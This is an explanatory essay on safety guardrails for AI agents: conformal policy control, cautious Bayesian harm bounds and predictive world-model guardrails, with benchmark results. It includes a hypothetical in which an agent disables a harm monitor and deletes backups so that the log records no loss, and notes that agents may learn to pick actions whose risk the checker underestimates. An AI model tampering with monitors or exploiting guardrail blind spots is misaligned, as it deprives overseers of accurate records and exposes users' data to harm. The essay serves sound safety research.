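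The method tests every plausible fitness value for the designed protein. For each trial value, it computes a weight for every measured protein. It leaves that protein out, refits the model to the other measured proteins plus the designed protein with the trial value as its fitness, and computes how likely the design procedure would then have been to propose the protein it left out. The weight is this probability divided by the protein's original sampling probability. The method keeps the trial value if the designed protein's error isn't unusually large compared with the weighted errors of the measured proteins.

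The resulting set contains the true fitness with at least the stated probability, for any kind of model and any amount of data. The proof assumes that a given protein's fitness follows the same distribution however it was chosen, and that the design procedure only selects proteins that the original sampling could have produced.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on 8,192 fluorescent proteins whose brightness other researchers had already measured. They fitted models to between 96 and 384 of these proteins, then designed new proteins with varying emphasis on high predicted brightness. Over 2,000 trials per setting, sets with a 90% target contained the true value about 90% of the time, and at most 92.4%. But with strong emphasis on high predictions and little data, many sets covered the entire range of brightness in the dataset.

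The same pattern held for virus shells used in gene therapy, a dataset of more than 8 million measurements. The sets again contained the true value about 90% of the time, but at the strongest setting, more than 17% of the designed proteins had sets of infinite size. This is a much better way to fail than that of the Hurricane Lee surrogates, which were wrong without any sign of it, because the engineer can see from an infinite set that the forecast is useless.

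Fannjiang and colleagues suggest using the intervals to decide how strongly to favor high predictions. In their red fluorescence example, favoring high predictions more strongly kept raising the model's predicted fitness, but past a moderate setting, the lower end of the interval became less and less likely to exceed the fitness of a natural protein. However, choosing a setting this way voids the guarantee, which requires a design procedure fixed in advance. If someone picks the procedure after looking at the intervals, it depends on the data in an additional way that the weights don't account for.

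This can cause real failures, as Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) show with a simple control problem in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*. A system must keep its position at zero or above. The surrogate predicts that pushing forward moves the system forward, but it actually moves the system backward. The test policy always pushes backward, so the real system moves forward, away from zero, and every test run is safe. A conformal margin computed from those runs covers the surrogate's error in the desired share of them.

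Now an engineer builds a new controller that uses this margin for safety. Near the edge, it pushes forward by at least the margin, and the real system goes over. A larger margin would only make it push harder. The margin was valid for the old policy but not for the new one created by using it. To solve this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues change the controller in small steps, collect new runs after each step, and widen the margin by a proven limit on how much the error can grow in one step. Their method requires knowing how sharply the system responds to changes in the controller, and being able to run each new controller safely enough to collect data.

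### Conformal Policy Control, step by step

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. The method starts with a safe policy, whose average loss is within the user's tolerance. The loss can be any bounded measure of harm, for example 1 if a command loses data and 0 if it doesn't. The user runs the safe policy, records the losses, and sets some records aside for calibration. The user can then train a new policy on the rest by any method.

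The method then limits the new policy with a likelihood-ratio cap, B. The capped policy gives each action a probability proportional to

min(q(a), B × p(a))

where p is now the safe policy and q the new one. With a very low cap this is the safe policy, and with a very high cap it is the new policy. On the server, a cap of 5 leaves the first two commands at 0.50 and 0.30 and cuts resizing from 0.20 to 0.05. These add up to 0.85, so dividing by 0.85 gives final probabilities of about 0.59, 0.35 and 0.06. The rate of data loss is 2.9%, compared with 0.5% for the safe policy and 10% for the new one. (Dividing by 0.85 also raises the ratio for resizing to 5.9, slightly above the cap. When the policies barely overlap, this effect can undo most of the cap, so the calibration has to use the final probabilities.)

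The method chooses the cap by testing increasing values. For each value, it weights each calibration record by how much more likely the capped policy is to take the recorded action than the policies that generated the records were. It also adds one imaginary action with the largest plausible weight and the worst possible loss, to allow for the unknown next action. It stops at the first cap whose weighted average loss exceeds the tolerance and keeps the previous one.

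Suppose the company has 1,000 calibration records in the safe policy's proportions, so that 10 are resizes and 5 of those lost data. A cap of 5 gives an estimated loss rate of 3.5%, and a cap of 6 gives 4.2%. With a tolerance of 4%, the method chooses a cap of 5. It has to stop at the first cap that fails because a higher one might pass by luck. Picking the highest cap that passes, regardless of earlier failures, would favor caps whose risk the data happen to understate, which is the optimizer's curse again.

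The last step is to draw actions from the capped policy. Rejection sampling does this without summing the probabilities of all possible actions, which is infeasible when there are many. The agent draws an action from the new policy, accepts it with probability min(1, B × p(a)/q(a)), and draws again if it rejects it. With a cap of 5, the server's agent always accepts the first two commands and accepts a resize a quarter of the time.

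Prinster and colleagues prove that for losses between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of α, the average loss is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε

where ε measures how much, in relative terms, the chosen cap changes when someone swaps one calibration record for another. The method needs no model of which actions are harmful. The reweighted log does the surrogate's job, and the only change it has to correct for is a change in the agent's own probabilities, which the agent's operator can compute.

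### How the method performed

One of the three main experiments tested a related method for setting thresholds, without a change of policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions from four collections, and the method removed claims below a confidence threshold to keep the share of false claims among the rest below a target. The targets ranged from 0.5% to 10%. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share stayed at or below every target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods. GPT-3.5-Turbo also decided which claims were true by comparing them with reference answers, so the guarantee limits the share of claims that this model judged false.

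Another experiment used Conformal Policy Control to choose which data to learn from. A model started with 48 records and added 10 more, one at a time, with a selection rule that favored the records it was most uncertain about. Prinster and colleagues set up the experiment so that unusual records were likely to be off limits, which made the selection rule conflict with the constraint. On all three datasets, covering robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending, the method kept violations at the target of 20% while prediction error fell. In some cases the error ended up lower than it did without the constraint.

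The hardest test was an artificial version of protein design. A small language model with 14 million parameters generated sequences of 32 symbols, and some pairs of neighboring symbols made a sequence infeasible. Over 20 rounds of training toward higher scores, the uncontrolled model's share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. Conformal Policy Control kept the share near whatever limit the user chose. When that limit was above 60%, it also found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled model, probably because it wasted fewer attempts on infeasible ones.

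A tolerance of 60% makes sense when a failure wastes only one test. Results at that tolerance are weak evidence about whether the method is practical for a server, where the tolerance might be one disaster in a million commands. With 1,000 calibration records, the imaginary worst-case action alone adds about 0.1% to the estimated risk, even for the safe policy, so certifying a risk of one in a million takes at least a million records.

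The theorem also assumes exact weights, but the experiments used an approximation. Computing the exact weights requires a sum over every possible order of the past data, which is impossible for more than a few records. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, note that nobody has established how close this approximation is to the exact weights. They propose a different approximation, which is quick to compute and gave less variable risk estimates than ordinary likelihood-ratio weights in their test on breast cancer diagnosis.

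Guo and colleagues are mainly concerned that a guarantee on average risk can allow a high risk in some deployments. Suppose a method deploys a harmless policy for nine companies out of ten and a policy with a 30% risk for the tenth. The average risk is 3%, which satisfies a tolerance of 4%, but the tenth company still faces a 30% risk. They instead require that the probability of the deployed policy's risk exceeding the tolerance be at most δ.

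The method estimates how far the data might understate the risk of the candidate policy with the largest estimation error. It multiplies each record's contribution to the error by a random number, finds the largest error across the candidates, and repeats this many times. It then adds a high percentile of these largest errors to every risk estimate and discards any candidate whose adjusted estimate exceeds the tolerance. If none is left, it uses the safe policy.

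In 500 runs on breast cancer data, with a tolerance of 4% missed cancers and δ at 10%, the method met its target. It also did so in a stock-picking task and a test of safe question answering, although the latter used a fixed series of models that didn't learn from the collected data. On the medical questions, the earlier threshold method met its targets on average but not with high probability, as expected. The new method's guarantee is stronger, but its proof is weaker because it holds only in the limit of infinite data. It therefore doesn't give a definite probability for any particular number of records.

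### Where the guarantees run out

Even Guo and colleagues' version limits only a policy's average risk, not the risk of each action. A policy can meet a 1% tolerance even if one in a hundred of its actions is certain to cause harm. Someone deciding whether to deploy the policy may accept that, but someone reviewing one proposed command needs a bound on that command's risk, which requires different assumptions.

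The methods also need the probability of each action under both policies. This is easy to compute for a model that writes a command directly, since its operator can multiply the probabilities of the command's tokens. But many agents reason before acting, so the probability of a command is an average over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, which nobody can compute exactly. Prinster and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio of the two probabilities when they aren't available, but note that the guarantee fails if the estimate is wrong.

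The environment also has to stay the same, meaning that commands have the same effects as in testing and the agent meets each situation as often as it did then. If the company moves its backups onto disks attached inside cache folders, last year's harm rates for deleting those folders no longer apply, and the change won't show up in any likelihood ratio. The agent can also change the environment itself. If it reorganizes the server in the morning, it is working in new situations by the afternoon. A cap on its choices in each situation doesn't limit how often those situations arise.

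The most serious limitation arises when the stronger system does things the reference policy never did. If p(a) is zero, the cap also gives the action a probability of zero, so the guarantee holds only because the agent can't take the action. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but the cap can still make an action almost impossible. If the stronger system writes a 30-token command, and each token is three times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the likelihood ratio is 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion. With a cap of 5, rejection sampling would accept that command about once in 40 trillion tries.

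Limiting how far a new agent can depart from the old one restricts good new actions as much as bad ones. If the old agent found the best repair for a fault once in 10,000 attempts, a new agent that is at most 10 times as likely to take any action will find it at most once in 1,000. A company that wants the best repair every time has to judge the repair command by what it would do, because the record of past commands contains almost no information about it.

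## Can a cautious set of hypotheses bound the risk of a single action?

To judge a repair command that no earlier agent has run, the company needs a theory of how the server works. It can test the theory on ordinary commands and, if the theory passes, use it to predict what new commands will do. But several theories may fit the log about equally well and still predict different results for the new command.

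In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose keeping every theory that is still plausible and judging each action by the one that predicts the most harm. They compare this to consulting a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data. One expert is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that expert, whereas the committee's highest estimate of the risk is always at least as high as that expert's. This bounds the risk of a single action, while conformal methods bound an average over many.

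### Three theories about one command

Each theory has a prior, its probability before any data, and a posterior, its probability given the data. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability the theory assigned to the data. Suppose the agent wants to delete a cache folder, and the surrogate has three theories about it.

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of losing data |
| --- | --- | --- |
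| The folder holds only cached files | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Another program sometimes stores files there | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| A backup disk is attached inside it | 0.02 | 0.9 |

The average prediction, weighted by posterior probability, is about 0.023. Most of that comes from the backup disk theory, even though it is the least plausible.

For the cautious bound, the surrogate ranks the theories from most to least plausible. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest prediction among the theories it keeps. With α = 0.05, the backup disk theory falls short of the 0.05 posterior it needs, so the surrogate drops it and the bound is 0.05. With α = 0.01, the surrogate keeps all three theories and the bound is 0.9. A company that tolerates a 10% risk would run the command with α = 0.05 and block it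 with α = 0.01.

Bengio and colleagues prove what α has to be (Proposition 4.5). If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. The bound of 0.9 holds with 95% confidence only if the true theory had a prior above 0.2, which it did if the three theories started out equally likely. The theorem can't give 95% confidence in the bound of 0.05, because the true theory's prior would have to be above 1.

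Because the guarantee covers every action at once, it still holds after a search through thousands of commands for one with a low bound. It can also hold when the agent knows more than the surrogate. If the agent knows that the backup disk is there, the average of 0.023 is far too low, however carefully the surrogate computed it. The bound of 0.9 is still valid, because the surrogate kept the theory that the disk is there.

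### Why the true theory stays in the set

The agent and the server both change over time, so the commands aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution. The proof allows for this by tracking the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability, which never rises on average.

For example, suppose two theories start at 0.5 each, so the reciprocal of the true theory's probability is 2. The true theory gives tonight's backup an 80% chance of finishing on time, and the other gives it 50%. If the backup is on time, the true theory's posterior rises to 0.615 and the reciprocal falls to 1.625. If the backup is late, the posterior falls to 0.286 and the reciprocal rises to 3.5. The average reciprocal is 0.8 × 1.625 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 2.

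A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a stock whose price never rises on average. If the stock had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, you could buy it, sell when it did, and make money on average. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior is also a positive quantity that never rises on average, so with at least 95% probability the posterior never falls below a twentieth of its prior. In that case, if α is smaller than a twentieth of the prior, the surrogate never drops the true theory, and the highest prediction among the kept theories is at least as high as the true one.

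This limit is close to the best possible. An event can occur early on that has a 5% chance under the true theory but is certain under a rival. If the two theories make the same predictions afterward, later evidence can't restore the true theory's probability relative to the rival's.

Bengio and colleagues prove a different result for independent data from a fixed source (Proposition 3.3). The surrogate picks the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. After enough observations, that theory's predicted probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability.

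The proof has two steps. First, as data accumulate, the true theory eventually has a higher posterior probability than any other. Second, the cautious theory is the one with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, so its product is at least as high as the true theory's. Since its posterior probability is no higher than the true theory's, its predicted harm must be at least as high.

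In the cache folder example, the three products are 0.0009, 0.004 and 0.018, so this rule picks the backup disk theory and also gives a bound of 0.9. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, which depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. If 5% of commands of some kind fail and a rival theory predicts 1%, it takes about 110 commands on average to shift the odds by a factor of 100 in favor of the correct theory. If two theories make the same predictions about every command in the log, no amount of logging will distinguish them. Proposition 3.3 doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that all the theories make different predictions about the data.

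Proposition 4.5 does cover this case, but the guardrail may keep blocking commands that nobody has run. When all the theories have the same prior, a 95% guarantee means that the surrogate can drop a theory only after evidence has cut its posterior to less than a twentieth of its prior. If a theory predicts harm from an untried kind of command, its posterior may never fall that far. Theories that connect old commands with new ones can avoid this problem. A theory about how deletion works makes predictions about every folder, so ordinary deletions can provide evidence about unusual ones.

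### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules in a simulated bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions. The agent knows the ten random bits that describe each action, but another ten bits are hidden from it. An action's average reward is the number of positions where its own bit and the hidden bit are both 1, and each reward also includes random noise.

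If a reward exceeds a threshold, set at roughly the best action's average reward, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The agent favors actions with high expected rewards, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion. The researchers intended this to resemble cases in which what a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

Each of the 1,024 possible settings of the hidden bits is a theory. All start equally likely, and the agent updates their probabilities after every reward. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. Before each step, a guardrail forbids any action whose estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeds a limit, C, and the episode ends early if it forbids all ten actions. The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes.

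| Guardrail | How it estimates harm | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating | Uses the true hidden bits | Almost no deaths when C is small, but many at C = 0.1 |
| Posterior average | Averages over all theories | No deaths when C is small, frequent deaths when C is larger, and generally less reward than cheating |
| Proposition 3.3 | Uses the theory with the highest posterior times harm | Very cautious, with few deaths and little reward |
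| Proposition 4.5 | Uses the worst theory it has kept | Depends strongly on α |

The deaths under the cheating guardrail at C = 0.1 show how a tolerable risk per action adds up over many actions. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is 93%.

With α close to 1, the Proposition 4.5 guardrail keeps few theories and rarely blocks anything, so deaths are frequent. The added risk increases reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 deaths start to come so early that reward falls again. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocks almost everything. At intermediate values of α, it does about as well as the posterior average, sometimes a little better or worse.

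This result is disappointing for the cautious bound because averaging is simpler. The theorem's guarantee also doesn't cover the middling settings. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005, where the guardrail is extremely cautious.

A separate test had the agent choose actions at random and measured how often the guardrail's estimate was at least the true risk. For large α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 50%. The overall rate does not show this because safer actions kept it high.

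One remedy for too much caution is to let someone else decide. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that keeps its most plausible theories until they cover a set share of the posterior, then chooses the action with the best worst-case result under those theories. In the cache folder example, a share of 95% would keep two theories and a share of 99% would keep all three. If a mentor, such as a human, might do much better than that worst case, the agent sometimes hands over the decision. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. They also prove that, with suitable settings, the agent probably never causes an event that hasn't happened before, even if nobody listed that event as dangerous.

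### When the truth isn't among the theories

All these guarantees assume that the surrogate gives the true theory a nonzero prior probability. This was certain in the bandit game, because the researchers listed all 1,024 possibilities. It is the assumption most likely to fail when a small model predicts the effects of a stronger model's commands.

Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a coin is fair, but the only available theories are that it favors heads and that it favors tails by the same amount. Similarly, suppose half of all attempts to restart some service on the server fail, and the surrogate's two theories, equally likely at first, are that 30% fail and that 70% fail. After 100 attempts with 45 failures, an ordinary result when the true rate is 50%, the odds in favor of the 30% theory are about 4,800 to 1. With α at 0.01, the surrogate drops the other theory and bounds the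 risk at 30%, when it is really 50%.

More data won't help. The surrogate will keep switching forever between which of the two false theories it favors, and the odds will at times become more and more extreme in each direction. So it can be almost certain of one theory and later almost certain of the other.

When the true theory is missing from the set and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, where closeness is measured by how well a theory predicts the data as a whole. Such a theory may be excellent on ordinary commands and badly wrong about a rare disaster. The straight line that O'Hagan fitted to a machine with friction had the same problem, because it was nearly right where there were observations but not elsewhere.

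*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft on a web forum, argues that checking whether the hypotheses include the truth is as hard as the original safety problem. That check would require verifying that the system models the world well enough to foresee harm, which is the assurance the bound was supposed to provide.

The bound holds if the surrogate's set of theories includes either the true theory or a false one that predicts at least as much harm from the proposed action. For example, a theory that overstates how much data a command will destroy can still lead the guardrail to block that command. But someone has to have included such a theory, and it has to explain the log well enough to stay in the set. If the agent's command relies on a flaw in the disk's controller, and every theory in the set assumes the controller is reliable, then even the most pessimistic theory may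 predict no harm.

Theories can also be true but too vague. A theory that 1% of cache folders have a backup disk attached gives each folder a 1% risk, which does not protect against an agent that has seen the listings. The surrogate needs either a theory of how the agent picks folders or a separate hypothesis that a disk is attached inside this particular folder. That hypothesis has a prior of 0.01, so 95% confidence requires an α below 0.0005. The guardrail would then block the deletion until evidence, such as a listing of the folder, made the hypothesis about twenty times less likely.

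A much larger set of theories would be more likely to include the truth. Cohen and Hutter suggest using all theories that a computer program could express, which makes it almost harmless to assume that the truth is in the set. But they acknowledge that the calculation then becomes intractable. The priors also become tiny. A common rule halves a theory's prior for every extra bit needed to write it down, so a 1,000-bit theory gets a prior of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. To be sure of keeping that theory, the surrogate would have to keep almost every theory that the data hadn't completely ruled out, including many that predict disaster from harmless actions. This would make the bound less useful, even though the broader set makes it more trustworthy.

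### Harm that occurs and harm that someone records

The surrogate learns about harm from records, which can be wrong. On the server, a monitoring program might write "data lost" in the log whenever files disappear unexpectedly. The surrogate could then have two theories that differ only in what the label means. One predicts when data will be lost, and the other predicts when the monitor will record a loss.

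As long as the monitor works, both theories make the same predictions, so their relative odds never change. If the theory about real losses starts out as likely as the other, each still has a posterior of 0.5 after ten thousand correctly labeled commands.

Suppose the agent runs a command that stops the monitor and deletes the backups, and the log shows no loss. The theory about records predicted this, but the theory about real losses gave it only a 1% chance. The odds shift by a factor of 100 against the theory about real losses, and its posterior falls to 0.0099. This is below the α threshold of 0.01, so the surrogate drops the theory after that single command. From then on, the surrogate treats disabling the monitor as a way to prevent harm.

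Christiano and colleagues' vault has the same problem, since the cameras may show a diamond that is no longer there. They describe a similar effect from labeling errors in training. If the humans who label the examples ever make a mistake, a reporter that predicts what humans would conclude fits the labels better than one that reports what really happened, because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on adding more cameras, because although many independent sensors may help, a sufficiently sophisticated plan could defeat all of them.

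The cautious set offers some protection here. If α is small enough, both theories are very likely to remain in it until the first recording failure. If the theory about real losses also counts tampering with the monitor as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Averaging would give less protection, because the theory about records would lower the estimated risk. Either way, the surrogate needs to have the theory about real losses from the start, recognize which commands would stop the monitor, and block the first one.

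### From the bound to a working guardrail

Bengio and colleagues present their method as part of "guaranteed safe AI," a broader 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. In that proposal, a system needs a world model, which may be a probability distribution over theories, a safety specification that defines unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether an action might violate the specification. The cautious bound is a candidate for the verifier. It assumes that someone has already supplied good theories and a definition of harm.

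Even then, the bound is difficult to compute, because nobody can list every plausible theory of a large company's servers as easily as they can list 1,024 theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to propose plausible theories quickly, but they note that finding the cautious set this way is much harder than approximating the posterior. They also suggest working with partial theories, much as people think through a risky decision by imagining what could go wrong. But a trained network would make errors, and the agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

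LawZero, which Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, is trying to build such a predictor, called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it as a guardrail for other AI systems. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety policy. It could also reject questions whose premise it considers almost impossible, because its conditional probabilities are unreliable in those cases. This could be a useful precaution when a stronger agent does something that none of the surrogate's theories can explain.

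LawZero's more recent design uses an average over theories instead of the worst plausible one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that compares the odds of harm if the system releases an output with the odds if it withholds it. The predictor's estimates are meant to approximate the posterior average. If the probability of harm from leaving the cache folder alone is 0.001, deleting it raises the odds of harm by a factor of about 23 under the average estimate of 0.023, and by a factor of about 9,000 under the backup disk theory alone.

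The choice matters less if the posterior is accurate and the agent has no extra information. But the 2026 paper guarantees safety only relative to the posterior, and does not establish whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards.

Its main theorem bounds a different risk, that training might produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. Before training, some share of the predictors at each level of training error is dangerous. The probability that training produces a dangerous one is at most the largest such share times a limit on how much training can increase that share. Neither number can be computed directly in practice. The paper argues that the share is tiny because the harms it considers require many mistakes that fit together. In its example, a mental health chatbot does serious harm only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100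 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

A single mistake can delete the only copy of the backups. With the same illustrative figure, one predictor in 100 would allow the deletion. The paper explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated errors caused by too little data or computing power, which are the errors to expect from a weaker surrogate.

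*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes restoring the caution by having the predictor report a range of probabilities for harm. The guardrail would check the top of the range and could then allow the action, refuse it or refer the decision to someone else. For the cache folder, the company could see from a range of 0.001 to 0.9 that the surrogate has too little information, which it couldn't see from an average of 0.023.

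LawZero's 2026 safety argument leaves much of the experimental testing to future work. In July 2026, LawZero announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the main parts of Scientist AI at scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under development.

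## Does predicting consequences before acting make AI agents safer?

LawZero's Scientist AI is still under development, but other researchers have built simpler predictive guardrails and tested them on working agents. In these systems, a language model serves as the world model and writes a forecast of what an action will do, instead of computing a cautious bound over many theories.

The agent proposes an action, such as a click or a shell command. The world model predicts the action's immediate effect and any problems it could cause later. A rule then either allows the action or returns it to the agent with an explanation, and the agent proposes a different action.

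Most existing guardrails are reactive, judging an action only by what they can see at the time. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao et al., 2026) gives an example where this isn't enough. An agent setting up a software project finds the wrong version of Python on the computer, so it changes the version for the whole system. The project now runs, but the change breaks the package manager and other critical services that needed the old version, and fixing them may require reinstalling the operating system.

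### How SafePred checks an action

SafePred guards agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before each step, its world model receives the screen's contents, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety policies. It predicts how the screen will change, then describes the longer-term impact, such as whether the action will block a later step or do something irreversible. This description is a short summary because Chen and colleagues consider simulating the future step by step too unreliable.

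The world model also lists the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns the violations into a risk score. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent can go ahead. Otherwise, the agent receives the explanation and revises both its action and its plan. This repeats up to a maximum number of attempts.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two sets of tasks. OS-Harm covers ordinary desktop work in which the agent may misbehave or encounter planted instructions, and WASP covers planted instructions on websites. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and SafePred ran on Qwen3-Max. The researchers compared SafePred with HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail that also ran on Qwen3-Max, and with adding general safety instructions to the agent's prompt. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks.

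| Guardrail | Violations in 100 OS-Harm tasks | OS-Harm tasks completed | Violations in 84 WASP tasks | WASP tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 | 22 | 38 | 53 |
| Safety instructions | 5 | 16 | 19 | 46 |
| HarmonyGuard | 7 | 24 | 6 | 64 |
| SafePred | 1 | 35 | 2 | 82 |

SafePred had the fewest violations and completed the most tasks. But one violation in 100 tasks is compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%, and a language model labeled the violations.

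The evidence about delayed harm is much thinner. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks. The agent violated a policy in three of them without a guard, three with HarmonyGuard and none with SafePred, so the advantage of prediction on long-term risks is a difference of only three tasks. The paper lists SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35%, but that is its rate on all 100 tasks. The paper's other figures imply 11 of 44, or 25%, compared with 10 of 44 for the unguarded agent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed harms.

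These experiments also barely test the problem of selecting among actions. SafePred can compare several candidates, but the agent proposed only one at a time. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), warns that a planner can favor actions whose outcomes the world model predicts too optimistically, an instance of the optimizer's curse.

### Optional advice and enforced checks

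A correct forecast makes an agent safer only if it changes what the agent does. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three setups. The agent either had no world model, could consult one but was free to ignore its advice, or had to pass a check that blocked actions with a high predicted risk.

Four agents ran in two simulated environments. One, HarnessAudit, consists of digital office work. It gives a safety score out of 100, which falls when the agent uses tools, opens resources or passes on information in ways the rules forbid. A separate score measures how much of the task the agent completed.

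| Agent | Safety, no forecasts | Safety, enforced check | Completion, no forecasts | Completion, enforced check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The enforced check raised every agent's safety score on office work, but Gemini's gain of 2.7 points could be mostly noise, since the three scores Zhao and colleagues report for the Qwen agent without forecasts range from 76.8 to 78.8. GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra had larger gains but completed clearly less work.

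The household tasks, from the IS-Bench benchmark, gave worse results. With the enforced check, the share of tasks that Gemini completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33%, but the share fell from 28% to 21% for GLM and slightly for the other two agents.

Checking actions also uses many more tokens. Average use on office tasks rose from about 135,000 tokens per task to 850,000, or 6.3 times as many, because the guardrail rereads the history for every proposed action and the agent must rewrite blocked actions. On household tasks, use rose 3.2-fold. *DreamGuard* (2026) identifies the same problem with guardrails that use a language model to look ahead, and proposes a world model that needs less computation. Reducing computation is one of the main reasons to use a small surrogate.

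Letting agents choose when to consult a world model did little for safety. On office tasks, the safety score rose by 2.6 points for GPT-5.6-Terra and 0.6 for Gemini, and fell for the other two agents. The agents consulted the world model in only 25% to 47% of these tasks. They changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but at most 20% of the recorded cases were corrections from an unsafe action to a safe one. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model.

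The agents may have been right to ignore forecasts that weren't very good. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) avoided this problem by giving nine models an exact copy of the environment in which to try out actions, across grid puzzles, navigation and robot manipulation. The simulator was always right, so any failure had to come from how the agent used it.

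Average success fell for six of the nine models, rose slightly for two and stayed the same for one. GPT-5 used the simulator in 21% of tasks, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48%. Llama-4-Maverick used it in more than 99% of tasks, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Requiring every agent to simulate before acting lowered average results further.

Qian and colleagues found that agents got stuck in loops, kept revising their plans without acting on them, or misread the simulated results. Agents also tended to simulate only the option they already favored and treat a plausible result as confirmation. Qian and colleagues suggest having agents simulate several options and compare the outcomes. Their experiment measured task success rather than safety, and the models are now old, but it shows that even a perfect forecast can fail to help an agent, or make it perform worse, if the agent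 uses it badly.

The same pattern appears in one of Zhao and colleagues' cases, where an agent prepared a compliance report and consulted the world model before filing it. The model predicted zero risk, which the agent took as support for filing. The benchmark's evaluator then recorded a violation of an access rule.

An enforced check has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to listen. It does depend on the forecast being right.

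### Forecasting risks several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues also used recorded runs to test forecasts separately from the agents. They gave each of seven world models the situation and the proposed action, and the model predicted whether that action, or a specific later one, would break a safety rule. The latest action tested was the fifth after the proposed one in office work and the second after it in household tasks.

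Accuracy is misleading in such a test because most actions are harmless, so a world model that never flags a risk can still score well. Recall, the share of risky actions that the model flags, is more useful. Zhao and colleagues often found fairly high accuracy alongside low recall, and some models with lower accuracy were better at catching risks.

Recall fell sharply beyond the first step for several models, even when accuracy stayed about the same. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained specifically to predict environments, lost fairly little recall when it judged the later step directly, and some models' recall recovered at the longest horizon in the household tasks.

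I think much of this decline occurs because, to judge a later action, the world model also has to predict what the agent will do next, which may require being as strong as the agent. If it predicted each next action correctly 80% of the time, it would get all five right only about a third of the time.

A guardrail can often avoid this problem by waiting. If the agent will email a confidential file five steps from now, the guardrail can check the email when the agent proposes it. Long-range prediction matters when an earlier action, such as replacing the system's Python, would make later harm unavoidable. Even then, the guardrail may need to predict only what the computer will do, not what the agent will do.

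Some misses occurred because the world models lacked the relevant rules. A model may correctly predict that a report will contain customers' names but fail to flag the problem because its instructions don't include the company's ban on publishing them. In household tasks, high accuracy with low recall was especially common when the models had only general safety guidance or rules from other tasks. Giving them the full rules for the task could improve recall.

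Models also miss risks over short horizons. Scale Labs describes WebGuard, a dataset of 4,939 actions on 193 websites that people labeled as safe, low risk or high risk. In initial tests, frontier models from 2025 flagged fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. Current models may well do better.

### Inverted forecasts and real test runs

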